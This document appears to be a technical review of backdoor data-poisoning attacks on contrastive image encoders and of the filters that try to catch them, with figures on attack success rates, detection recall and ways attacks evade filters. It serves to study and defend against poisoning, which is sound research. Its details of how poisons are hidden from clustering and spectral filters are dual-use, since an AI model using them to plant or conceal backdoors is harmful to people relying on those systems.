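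For ε = 0.1, the bound rises and then falls:

| α | Calculation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.1/1.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.1/1.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1/0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.1/0.1 | −0.05 |

It peaks at about 0.55, when α is about 0.78. With a weak trigger, the triggered cat's embedding remains mostly that of a cat. With a very strong one, training can align the two views of a poison using the trigger alone, and then does little to associate the trigger with trucks.

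The lower bound can fall without the similarity itself falling. The mixture assumption is also stronger than it looks. A weighted average of two different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so if every embedding has length 1, the mixture can be exact only when the trigger and the truck already share an embedding. The theorem therefore nearly assumes its conclusion, and the experiments are better evidence.

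In one experiment, Li and colleagues added the trigger to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from all classes. For each triggered image, they found the 100 nearest neighbors in embedding space among augmented copies of clean images and measured the share that belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose from about zero to 100% and then fell back to zero. The attack success rate (ASR) followed the same pattern but started to fall later. In supervised training, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there.

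This means the attacker cannot strengthen the trigger indefinitely. It also limits the defender, because a trigger that pushes the poisons far from the target class ruins the attack, so a filter that relies on such a gap may find none when the attack works. However, because one curve lags the other, over some range of strengths the embeddings have started to separate while the backdoor still works, which gives a filter some chance of detecting the poisons.

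### Success rates, and where the 99% comes from

Li and colleagues measured the following ASRs at a 1% poison rate. The patch attack is the one by Saha and colleagues.

| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | patch | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
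| ImageNet-100 | patch | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | none | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

CTRL outperforms the patch in every column. But on ImageNet-100, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it fails on most images, even though a 1% poisoning rate covers the entire target class. The ASR also depends on the network. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it was 85.3% for a ResNet-18 but only 38.3% for ShuffleNet-V2, another convolutional network.

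The success rate of at least 99% in the paper's abstract depends on using a stronger trigger at test time than in the poisons. The CTRL figures in the table come from a test-time trigger twice as strong as the poisons' trigger. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 36% when the two strengths were equal and 99% when the test-time trigger was five times as strong. The 36% is uncertain, because another experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, gives 67.3%. A follow-up from the same group, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, reports 98.3% for SimCLR.

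### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presents a method designed for mislabeled poisons. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained classifier assigns real speed-limit signs and poisoned stop signs to the same class, but it uses different features for each. The activations of its last hidden layer, which serve as embeddings, should reflect this difference.

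The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data, groups the embeddings by label and reduces each group to a few dimensions. K-means then splits every group in two. In the original experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, this separated poisoned samples from clean ones more than 99% of the time. But k-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide which classes really contain two groups.

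The silhouette score is one way to decide. For a given picture, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the defender averages the scores over the class. An average near 1 means two compact clusters far apart, and one near 0 means that they overlap. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. If a class scores higher, the defender treats its smaller cluster as poison.

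CTRL poisons are images from the target class, so they carry no false labels. Activation clustering needs class labels, which pretraining data lack, so Li and colleagues supplied the true ones and ran the method on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. At a 1% poison rate, the 500 poisons made up a tenth of the target class, but that class still had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes. The method therefore failed to identify the target class or the poisoned images in it.

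This failure is weaker evidence of entanglement than it seems, because the silhouette score is also unreliable in supervised training. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments in which the score missed more than half of the attacks, even though the poisons had clearly separate embeddings and a defender who knew the target class could have removed them fairly well. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports a similar failure for frequency triggers in supervised training at a 0.4% poison rate. For one network, the ten class scores all fell between 0.31 and 0.34, so a defender using the suggested threshold would have flagged every class.

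Li and colleagues give no recall for activation clustering. K-means may have isolated many of the CTRL poisons without the silhouette score showing it.

### SCAn

SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyzer, compares each class with the others instead of examining it alone. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, assume that an embedding r from class t is a sum of two parts:

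r = μ_t + v

Here μ_t is the identity of the class, the part that all trucks share, and v is variation such as lighting or pose. They also assume v follows the same distribution in every class. A poisoned class does not fit this description because it contains two identities, μ₁ for the clean pictures and μ₂ for the poisons.

The defender estimates S, the covariance of the variation, from a small set of trusted pictures. For each class, an algorithm then searches for the best division into two subgroups and computes

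J_t = Σ [ (r − μ_t)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ_j) ]

The sum runs over the pictures in the class, and μ_j is the center of the subgroup that contains r. Each term measures how much closer a picture lies to its subgroup's center than to the center of the whole class, relative to ordinary variation. If J_t is far above the typical value for a class, the defender treats the class as poisoned and one of its subgroups as the poison.

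This worked well in supervised training. Tang and colleagues built a backdoor that responded to the trigger only on pictures from one class, which made the poisons hard to separate. On a traffic-sign dataset, activation clustering detected 95% of the poisoned classes only at a false-positive rate of 77.5%, while SCAn did so at 0.15%. SCAn also detected a cartoon image blended over the whole picture at 20% strength, so spreading a trigger across the picture is not enough on its own to defeat SCAn.

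To test SCAn on CTRL, Li and colleagues estimated the variation from 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and had SCAn sort 5,000 triggered pictures from 5,000 clean ones. They ran the same test on two supervised attacks, one with a frequency trigger like CTRL's and one with a 5-by-5 patch. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports the same figures for the frequency trigger, a new figure for the supervised patch, and a figure for a patch in contrastive training.

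| Trigger | Training | Paper | Recall at 0.5% false positives | at 1% | at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (CTRL) | contrastive | both | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Frequency | supervised | both | 63.0% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Patch | supervised | original | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Patch | supervised | follow-up | 51.5% | 71.8% | 85.5% |
| Patch | contrastive | follow-up | 28.4% | 63.3% | 76.7% |

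The three original figures at a 0.5% false-positive rate seem to separate the effect of the trigger from that of the training method. Under supervised training, replacing the patch with a frequency trigger lowers recall from 97% to 63%. Keeping the frequency trigger but replacing supervised training with contrastive learning lowers it further, to 28%. In these figures, each change lowers recall by about 35 percentage points.

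The follow-up makes the effect of the trigger much less certain. At the strictest setting, its supervised patch was harder to detect than the supervised frequency trigger, with recall of 51.5% for the patch and 63% for the frequency trigger. The follow-up does not explain the drop from 97%. It may have happened because the follow-up made its patch poisons only from pictures of the target class. A patch on a mislabeled picture from another class would probably stand out more.

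Within contrastive learning, the two triggers are equally hard to detect at a 0.5% false-positive rate. They differ only when the defender accepts more false positives; at 2%, SCAn finds 77% of the patched pictures but only 28% of CTRL's. So contrastive learning seems enough to explain the low recall at the strict threshold, while the frequency trigger prevents recall from improving at looser ones. Li and colleagues suggest that many triggered pictures end up in the same subgroup as the clean ones, and a looser threshold would not help detect those.

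### What 28% recall would leave behind

None of these figures measures recall on a realistically poisoned training set. Half of the pictures that SCAn sorted carried the trigger, compared with one in a hundred at a 1% poison rate, or one in ten within the target class. Groups of equal size are usually easier to separate than a large group and a small one, so recall on a real training set could well be lower. Li and colleagues do not say whether the 5,000 pictures carried the faint trigger of the poisons or the stronger one meant for test time. They also did not retrain an encoder after filtering, so the effect on the ASR has to be estimated.

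At 28% recall, SCAn would remove 140 of the 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and leave 360. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would also remove about 248 clean images. The poison rate would fall from 1% to 0.73%.

The ASR at that rate would still be high. Li and colleagues measured it at several poison rates on CIFAR-100, a set of the same size with 100 classes, using SimCLR:

| Poison rate | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% |
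|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 12% | 34% | 59% | 64% | 69% |

If SCAn performed equally well there, filtering would lower the ASR from 69% to about 64%. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was about 24% at a 0.1% poison rate, close to 50% at 0.5%, and 85% at 1%. Linear interpolation between the 0.5% and 1% results gives an ASR of about 66% after filtering. (The paper equates the 0.5% rate with 100 images, but 0.5% of 50,000 is 250.) To lower the ASR on CIFAR-100 to 12%, a filter would have to remove about 450 of the 500 poisons, a recall of 90%.

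This estimate treats the missed poisons as a random sample. SCAn is more likely to miss poisons whose embeddings lie closest to those of clean pictures, and these may contribute most to the backdoor. If so, the ASR after filtering would be higher than estimated.

A defender who cannot find the poisons can try to mask the trigger by adding random noise to the training images. When Li and colleagues tested this, the ASR stayed high at noise levels up to 16/255 and dropped to 16% at 25/255, where accuracy also fell by 2.1 percentage points. Because the defender does not know the trigger's strength, they cannot easily tell how much noise is enough.

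### Filtering a training set with 1% poison

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* includes more realistic tests, on a CIFAR-10 training set with 500 CTRL poisons. One test used ABL (anti-backdoor learning), which flags pictures whose training loss drops unusually fast. When ABL flagged 1% of the set, it caught 2.4% of the poisons, compared with 92.8% for the same kind of trigger in supervised training. In contrastive learning, the loss on poisons falls at about the same pace as the loss on clean pictures.

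A filter based on density did much better. In the embedding space of a SimCLR encoder, triggered images lay far closer to one another than the images of any clean class. The filter clusters the embeddings of the whole training set without labels and deletes the densest clusters. The researchers tried two standard clustering algorithms, DBSCAN and OPTICS, and retrained the encoder after filtering with DBSCAN. Without a filter, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.3%.

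| Clustering | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisons left | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN, at least 30 pictures per cluster | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 13.3% |
| DBSCAN, at least 100 pictures per cluster | 80.1% | 0.4% | about 100 | 43.8% |
| OPTICS | 99.6% | 0% | 2 | not given |

In the first row, the ASR is close to that of a clean encoder, although the defender loses about 5,000 clean pictures. In the second, the filter removes four in five poisons, but the backdoor still works on more than 40% of pictures. OPTICS gave the best detection figures but took an hour and a half, while DBSCAN took about ten seconds.

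Poisons can be both densely packed and entangled with the target class. If they form a tight cluster inside the more widely spread target class, the two groups may have nearly the same center, so a method that searches for two centers can miss the poisons. SCAn also assumes that both subgroups have the same spread, which would not hold here. This could explain why SCAn missed most of the triggered pictures while the density filter caught most of the poisons.

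The density result comes from one dataset and one training method, and it depends heavily on a setting that the defender has to choose without knowing the number of poisons. The trigger's strength is also unclear, because the follow-up describes the attack with the same strength as the original poisons but lists a value twice as high in its settings. If the poisons carried the stronger trigger, they may have been easier to find than the original ones.

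## Spectral signatures and the assumption that poisons stand apart

The density filter removes pictures whose embeddings lie close together. The older spectral signatures filter flags pictures whose embeddings lie far from the center of their class along one direction. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced it for supervised training. Like activation clustering and SCAn, it depends on latent separability, the assumption that a network trained on poisoned data gives poisoned and clean pictures in the same class clearly different embeddings. This assumption seems to hold less well in contrastive learning, whether or not the trigger is visible.

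### Scoring pictures along one direction

The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes each picture's embedding from a late layer and handles each labeled class separately. Write R(x_i) for the embedding of picture x_i and R̂ for the class average. The defender subtracts R̂ from every embedding and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector of this matrix, v, is the direction along which the centered embeddings spread most. A picture's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along v:

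τ_i = [ (R(x_i) − R̂) · v ]²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring pictures and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times the largest number of poisons the defender expects, and they do so in every class because the defender does not know which one is poisoned. With 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 5,000 trucks, they would delete 750 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 15% of the training set.

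A class might contain ten pictures with two-dimensional embeddings, of which eight are clean and two are poisons. The poisons could lie well to the right of the clean pictures or in the middle of them.

| Pictures | Embeddings | Score with poisons apart | Score with poisons mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 4 | 1 |
| 2 clean | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 clean | (−1, 2), (−1, −2) | 1 | 4 |
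| 2 clean | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 poisons, apart | (4, 1), (4, −1) | 16 | |
| 2 poisons, mixed in | (−1.5, 0), (−0.5, 0) | | 0 |

When the poisons stand apart, the class average is (0, 0). The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 44 and the squared vertical ones to 16, so v is the horizontal axis. Both poisons score 16, and no clean picture scores above 4. The defender deletes three pictures (1.5 × 2), which are the two poisons and one clean picture.

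With the poisons mixed in, the average is (−1, 0). After centering, the squared horizontal coordinates add up to 4.5 and the squared vertical coordinates to 14, so v is now the vertical axis. The poisons score 0, the lowest in the class, so the three pictures the filter deletes are all clean.

The change between the two cases is abrupt. If the poisons at (4, 1) and (4, −1) move left, the filter catches both until the gap between the group averages falls below about 2.7. Then v switches to the vertical axis, and the poisons score the same as most clean pictures.

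### How far apart the poisons must be

Let ε be the share of poisons in the class, μ_D and μ_W the average embeddings of clean pictures and poisons, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter separates the groups if ε is below 1/2 and

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

More exactly, some cutoff along v then has less than a share ε of the clean pictures beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisons short of it. The proof starts from the covariance of the whole class. With Δ = μ_D − μ_W, and Σ_D and Σ_W as the covariances of the two groups, it is

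Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds spread along the line between the two averages. If the averages are far enough apart, this term outweighs the ordinary variation, and v points mostly along that line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many members of a group can lie far from its average, then gives the cutoff.

The filter needs a wider gap to catch rare poisons because they contribute less to the covariance. The condition requires a gap of at least 7.7σ at ε = 0.1 and at least 24.5σ at ε = 0.01. It is sufficient but not necessary, since in the example above the filter works at a squared gap of 25, although the condition requires 52.5.

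In their own experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabeled pictures to one CIFAR-10 class, each marked with a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape. The filter usually left few or no poisons. Like PatchSearch, it did worst on the weakest backdoor. That backdoor had an ASR of 74.2%, and the filter missed 57 of its 250 poisons, though retraining still reduced the ASR to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The same calculation did not work on raw pixels, so the filter relies on the network to amplify the trigger.

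Mislabeling strengthens the network's response to the trigger during training, because the trigger is the only thing in a picture of a car that predicts the label "cat". CTRL's poisons carry no false labels, so the network doesn't have to let the trigger override the rest of the picture.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the filter in supervised training, against poisons with correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers ran the filter on only the poisoned class, which had about 800 pictures, including 100 poisons, and had it flag 135. It found no poisons in most of the class pairs tested and about half of them in one pair. Random selection would have caught about 15. The below-chance results suggest that the poisons lay closer to the center of the class than most clean pictures did, as in the second case of the example.

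### Replacing classes with clusters

Unlabeled data has no classes to center, so the defender has to group the images some other way. Treating the entire training set as one group is unlikely to work. At a 1% poison rate, the theorem would require a gap of 24.5σ between the clean and poisoned means, and the direction of greatest spread would probably separate animals from vehicles.

Clusters are the natural substitute for class labels, as in PatchSearch. A cluster that mixes several kinds of object need not be a problem. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and poisoned it with mislabeled cars, and the filter removed every poison in all eight runs. But those poisons had false labels and strong backdoors. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2018 reviewers remained concerned that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the filter. An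 uncurated web collection would probably contain many such outliers.

The share of poisons in a cluster is harder to control. The filter may catch a few poisons in a large cluster of trucks. But if poisons make up most of a cluster, its average lies among them, and the clean pictures become the outliers. In a cluster that contains only poisons, the scores only rank poisons against one another. On ImageNet-100, 650 poisons could fill about five of the 1,000 clusters that PatchSearch uses.

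Correct labels would not solve this problem on ImageNet-100. A 0.5% poison rate covers half of the target class, so ε is 1/2, just outside the range of the theorem. The deletion rule would then remove three quarters of every class. At 1%, the target class has no clean pictures left, and the rule would have to delete more pictures than each class contains.

The gap is also limited because an effective attack keeps the poisons close to the target class. Suppose the defender scales embeddings to length 1, as contrastive training commonly does, and let s be the average similarity between a poison and a clean picture of the target class. Expanding the square then shows that ‖μ_D − μ_W‖² is at most 2 − 2s. If s is 0.5, the squared gap is at most 1. For poisons that make up a tenth of the class, the theorem then applies only if the standard deviation in every direction is below about 0.13.

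### The same poisons with and without labels

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* mainly examines whether poisons mix with clean pictures. The researchers describe every attack by which pictures receive the trigger and how the attacker applies it, then hold these choices fixed and change the training method. For the patch and frequency triggers, they poison randomly chosen pictures of the target class in supervised training, SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. They use a third trigger, which a generator adapts to each picture, only in the supervised tests. There they poison pictures from all classes and give them false labels, because this trigger worked poorly with correct ones.

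Their measure of mixing is the entanglement ratio. They sample equal numbers of pictures from every class and treat the poisons as one more class. For each of 1,000 other clean pictures of the target class, they find the nearest neighbors in embedding space and count the share that are poisons. In supervised training, this share was about the same as for an unrelated class. In contrastive learning it was much higher. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisons made up about 31% of the neighbors, roughly as many as the target class itself. (The stated sample of 800 pictures per class cannot be right for CIFAR-100, which has only 600.)

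The two training methods differed in the same way on CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger. So the mixing seems to come mainly from contrastive learning, and an attacker does not need a faint trigger to produce it.

Choosing a different layer may not restore the separation between poisoned and clean images. The researchers cut off a SimCLR encoder at several depths and trained a classifier on the features from each. Accuracy and attack success rate rose together, from 64.5% and 15.2% at an early layer to 72.1% and 54.2% at an intermediate one and 83.1% and 86.4% for the full encoder. The encoder's response to the trigger thus develops alongside its response to ordinary content, and the entanglement ratios looked similar at the depths they tried.

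The existing training-set filters they ran were ABL, activation clustering and SCAn. They cite spectral signatures and SPECTRE, a later refinement, but tested neither. The paper discusses the filters alongside defenses that never clean the training set, such as Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a finished classifier, and STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The CIFAR-10 results, with SimCLR as the contrastive method, show why the two groups need separate treatment:

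| Defense and measure | Frequency, contrastive | Frequency, supervised | Patch, contrastive | Patch, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL: recall when it flags 10% of the training set | 56.0% | 99.8% | 32.2% | 99.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: anomaly index (above 2 means a backdoor) | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.09 | 4.57 |
| STRIP: recall at about 1% false positives | 1.1% | not given | 0.8% | 2.4% |

ABL, the only training-set filter in the table, did worse on the visible patch than on the frequency trigger, so its failure is little evidence that faintness helps poisons evade filters. Contrastive learning cannot fully explain the failures of Neural Cleanse and STRIP, because both also failed in supervised training. Neural Cleanse missed the frequency trigger, and STRIP missed most patches when the poisons had correct labels. With false labels, STRIP's recall on patches rose to 30.6%.

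Two further defenses repair a trained network by deleting parts of it. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean pictures. Pruning about 240 neurons eliminated the supervised backdoor, but in the contrastive encoder the ASR fell only as fast as accuracy did. CLP removes channels that are unusually sensitive to small changes, which it can estimate from the network's weights alone. It lowered the contrastive ASR to 14.3%, with 80.4% accuracy. When applied after a poorly tuned density filter, CLP lowered the ASR from 43.8% to 12.6%.

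### Mixed in but tightly packed

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* that pictures with a trigger form a dense group in embedding space, whatever class they came from. The density filter relies on this pattern. A tight group near the center of its class would get low spectral scores, so a filter that deletes the highest-scoring pictures would keep it.

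In the 2024 comparison, with the poison rate raised to 5%, or 2,500 pictures, the density filter caught 97.8% of the poisons at one setting and left about 55. The retrained encoder had an ASR of 59.8%. A more aggressive setting caught 98.8% and lowered the ASR to 19.9%, but it also removed about a tenth of the clean pictures.

### Attacks that remove the separation on purpose

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that six existing attacks on supervised training leave poisons separate from clean pictures in latent space, then built two attacks that mostly do not. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisons labeled as the target class. The table gives the recall of four filters on five of the eight attacks. A lower silhouette score, the measure used by activation clustering, means weaker separation.

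| Attack | Trigger | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blend | image blended over the whole picture | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| ISSBA | invisible, different for each picture | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Adaptive-Blend | parts of a blended image | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
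| Adaptive-Patch | several faint patches | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blend and ISSBA are the closest supervised counterparts to the faint triggers in this report. Spectral signatures missed more than a third of the poisons from these two attacks, while SPECTRE found nearly all of them. After filtering and retraining, Blend's attack success rate was 58.6% with spectral signatures and 5.7% with SPECTRE. So in supervised training, making a trigger invisible or spreading it across the whole image is not enough to evade SPECTRE.

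The two adaptive attacks also add the trigger to some images that keep their true labels. The network then can't predict the target class from the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with the image's content. The attacker also weakens and varies the trigger during training. Adaptive-Blend divides the trigger image into 16 pieces, blends a random half of them into each poison at 15% strength, and uses the full trigger image at 20% strength at test time. These changes scatter the poisons in embedding space and restore some of the lost attack success rate.

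Both changes are necessary. Without the correctly labeled pictures, SPECTRE's recall rose from 6.9% to 67.3%, and the ASR after retraining fell from 69.0% to 9.1%. With those pictures but a full-strength trigger throughout, recall was 28.0% and the ASR after retraining was 32.5%. Adaptive-Blend was also less effective than plain Blend before any defense, with an ASR of 76.5% compared with 89.0%. With 1,000 poisons, the filters began to detect it. Even in the main experiment, a linear boundary fitted with knowledge of the poisons still showed a difference between the groups.

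An attacker on unlabeled data cannot supply correct labels, so the method of Qi and colleagues does not transfer directly. Contrastive attacks may get a similar effect without it, because the poison's content ties it to the target class. CTRL also uses a stronger trigger at test time, and BLTO varies its perturbation from image to image. But CTRL does not scatter its poisons as Qi and colleagues do, which may be why a density filter can find them.

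DRUPE, an attack on self-supervised encoders by Tao and colleagues, goes further by trying to match the whole distribution of triggered embeddings to the clean one. According to Dai and colleagues, it combines a smooth estimate of each distribution's density with the sliced Wasserstein distance. To compute that distance, one projects both sets of embeddings onto many lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one set into the other. If the distributions agree along every line, they also agree along v, and neither the spectral score nor any other statistic computed from single embeddings carries information about the trigger.

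Such a match requires control of the encoder's training, because the attacker has to add the distance to the training objective. Dai and colleagues say the attack hides poisons from clustering-based defenses, but, as with INACTIVE, the victim has no poisoned training set to filter. *IPBA* (2025) has a related goal and minimizes the Wasserstein distance between poisoned and clean samples in federated learning. Participants there train copies of an encoder on their own pictures and send only the results to a central server, so the server has no pictures to filter either.

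### Stronger statistics

Spectral signatures fail when ordinary variation in a class exceeds the variation that the poisons add. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) notes the same limit and lists SPECTRE (Spectral Poison ExCision Through Robust Estimation) as a newer method. SPECTRE estimates the average and covariance of the clean pictures' embeddings with methods that a minority of poisons can barely influence. It then rescales the embeddings so that clean pictures spread equally in all directions, and looks for outliers.

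In the two-dimensional example, rescaling can make the filter work again when the poisons are 2.5 units from the clean average, just inside the range where the plain filter fails. The clean pictures vary less horizontally (variance 0.5) than vertically (1.75). Dividing each coordinate by its clean standard deviation therefore increases the gap to about 3.5, v turns back to the horizontal axis, and the poisons again have the highest scores. Rescaling does not help when the poisons are in the middle of the clean pictures, because there is almost no gap to enlarge. This agrees with the results of Qi and colleagues, where SPECTRE made the filter work on Blend but not on Adaptive-Blend.

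Beatrix, another detector from supervised learning, checks which features are active together. For each picture, it computes a Gram matrix, whose entries are products of pairs of features, and repeats this with higher powers of the features. The defender uses clean pictures to learn the normal range of each entry in each class, then flags pictures with too many entries outside their normal ranges.

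Suppose half of the clean pictures have the feature values (2, 0) and the other half have (0, 2). A poison at their average, (1, 1), has a spectral score of 0, but the product of its two features is 1, while the product is 0 for every clean picture. Beatrix can therefore detect a poison at the exact center of its class if the poison combines features in an unusual way. But Beatrix needs clean examples of each class, which a defender with only unlabeled web pictures does not have.

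### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A non-exhaustive search of work from these two years found no tests of spectral signatures on self-supervised encoders. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies the filter on models of program code and computes the scores separately for each label. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) poison networks that learn to sort unlabeled pictures into clusters, which is close to the setting where a label-free version of the filter would be useful. They argue that defenders cannot directly adopt supervised defenses such as spectral signatures. They test only distillation as a defense and leave screening unlabeled training data to future work.

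*BackdoorIDS* (2026) and *DEFUSE* (2026) check pictures submitted to a finished encoder instead of its training set. *BackdoorIDS* justifies this by arguing that people who use someone else's encoder often cannot obtain its pretraining data. A developer who collects the pictures and trains the encoder has that data and could run spectral signatures or SPECTRE on clusters of the encoder's embeddings.

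## Frequency inspection of the images themselves

Every filter described so far relies on a network trained on the suspect data, so it can fail when the network learns the backdoor weakly or places the poisons among clean pictures in embedding space. A defender can also inspect the pictures directly. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* that many triggers that look harmless to people leave unusual energy in a picture's high frequencies, which carry its finest detail. Their detector needs neither labels nor an encoder, so that overlap does not affect it. They tested it on attacks against supervised training, but the inspection does not depend on how the defender trains afterward.

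### The discrete cosine transform on eight pixels

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a row of pixels as a sum of cosine waves. For eight pixels x_0 to x_7, the strength of wave k is

X_k = c_k Σ x_n cos[ π(n + ½)k / 8 ]

where the sum runs over n from 0 to 7, c_0 is √(1/8), and c_k is 1/2 for the other waves. Wave 0 is constant and captures the average brightness. Wave 7 changes sign at every pixel.

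A row of pixels that brightens smoothly might have the values 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 110, 112, 114. Adding a faint pattern that alternates between +2 and −2 changes them to 102, 100, 106, 104, 110, 108, 114, 112.

| Wave | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth row | 302.6 | −12.9 | 0 | −1.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| With the pattern | 302.6 | −11.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 5.0 |

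No pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, but the strength of the highest-frequency component grew about fiftyfold. The pattern is easy to find at that frequency because the smooth row of pixels has almost no energy there.

For a whole picture, software applies the transform along the rows and then along the columns, so a color channel of 32 by 32 pixels yields 32 by 32 strengths. In natural photographs, the average strength falls roughly with the square of the frequency, because colors mostly change gradually. Zeng and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with and without various triggers, and every trigger they tried strengthened the high frequencies.

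Triggers change an image's frequency content in different ways. A pasted square has sharp edges, which require high-frequency components. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighboring pixels less alike. Some faint perturbations are themselves fine-grained noise. When a generative network generates the trigger, it usually enlarges a small internal image, and this upsampling leaves regular traces.

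### A detector trained on imitation triggers

To train the detector, the defender makes an altered copy of each picture in a clean set. The alterations are white or colored rectangles, random noise, shadows and a weak blend with another picture. The defender applies the DCT to both sets and trains a classifier to separate the clean spectra from the altered ones. Zeng and colleagues needed a network with six convolutional layers for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A single linear layer was enough for faces of 224 by 224 pixels, because a larger picture has more high-frequency components in which a trigger can show up.

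The defender therefore needs clean images from a similar source but does not need to know the trigger. The method still relies on some knowledge of attacks, since Zeng and colleagues chose alterations that resemble how known attacks add their triggers.

The detector was tested on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and PubFig (faces). None of the test triggers appeared in training.

| Trigger | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Recall, GTSRB | Recall, PubFig |
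|---|---|---|---|
| Small white square | 90.5% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Trojan square | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Small natural image pasted on | 99.6% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Watermark over the picture | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Cartoon blended over the picture | 96.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Faint perturbation over the picture | 99.99% | 100% | not tested |
| Perturbation of a few pixels | 100% | 99.9% | not tested |
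| Facial feature drawn by a generative network | not tested | not tested | 100% |

For the detector trained on spectra, the faint perturbation was among the easiest triggers to detect and the plain white square was the hardest, the reverse of what a human inspector would find. A similar detector trained on raw pixels found only 56% of the faint perturbations on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% of the white squares.

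Zeng and colleagues do not state a false-positive rate, but it follows from their accuracy figures. Half of each test set was clean, so accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of clean pictures that pass. On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 98.85% with a recall of 99.99% means 97.7% of clean pictures passed, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. The same calculation gives about 12% on GTSRB. On PubFig it gives 1.4%, except in the test with generated facial features, where it gives 12%.

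The equal mix is less of a problem here than for SCAn, because the detector classifies each image separately. Recall could still be lower on a training set if the attacker uses a fainter trigger there.

### False alarms among a million web pictures

The false-positive rate depends heavily on where the clean pictures come from. When Zeng and colleagues moved the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs without adjusting it, recall stayed above 96%, but the detector also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Tuning it with 100 clean signs and their altered copies reduced this to 17%, but also lowered recall on the blended cartoon from 96.2% to 45.7%.

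Suppose a developer collects a million web pictures, of which 5,000 are poisons, and the detector catches 99% of them. Those three false-positive rates would then give the following results:

| Source of the false-positive rate | Rate | Clean pictures flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 detector on CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | about 22,900 | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10 detector on GTSRB, tuned | 17% | about 169,000 | 2.8% |
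| CIFAR-10 detector on GTSRB, not tuned | 63% | about 627,000 | 0.8% |

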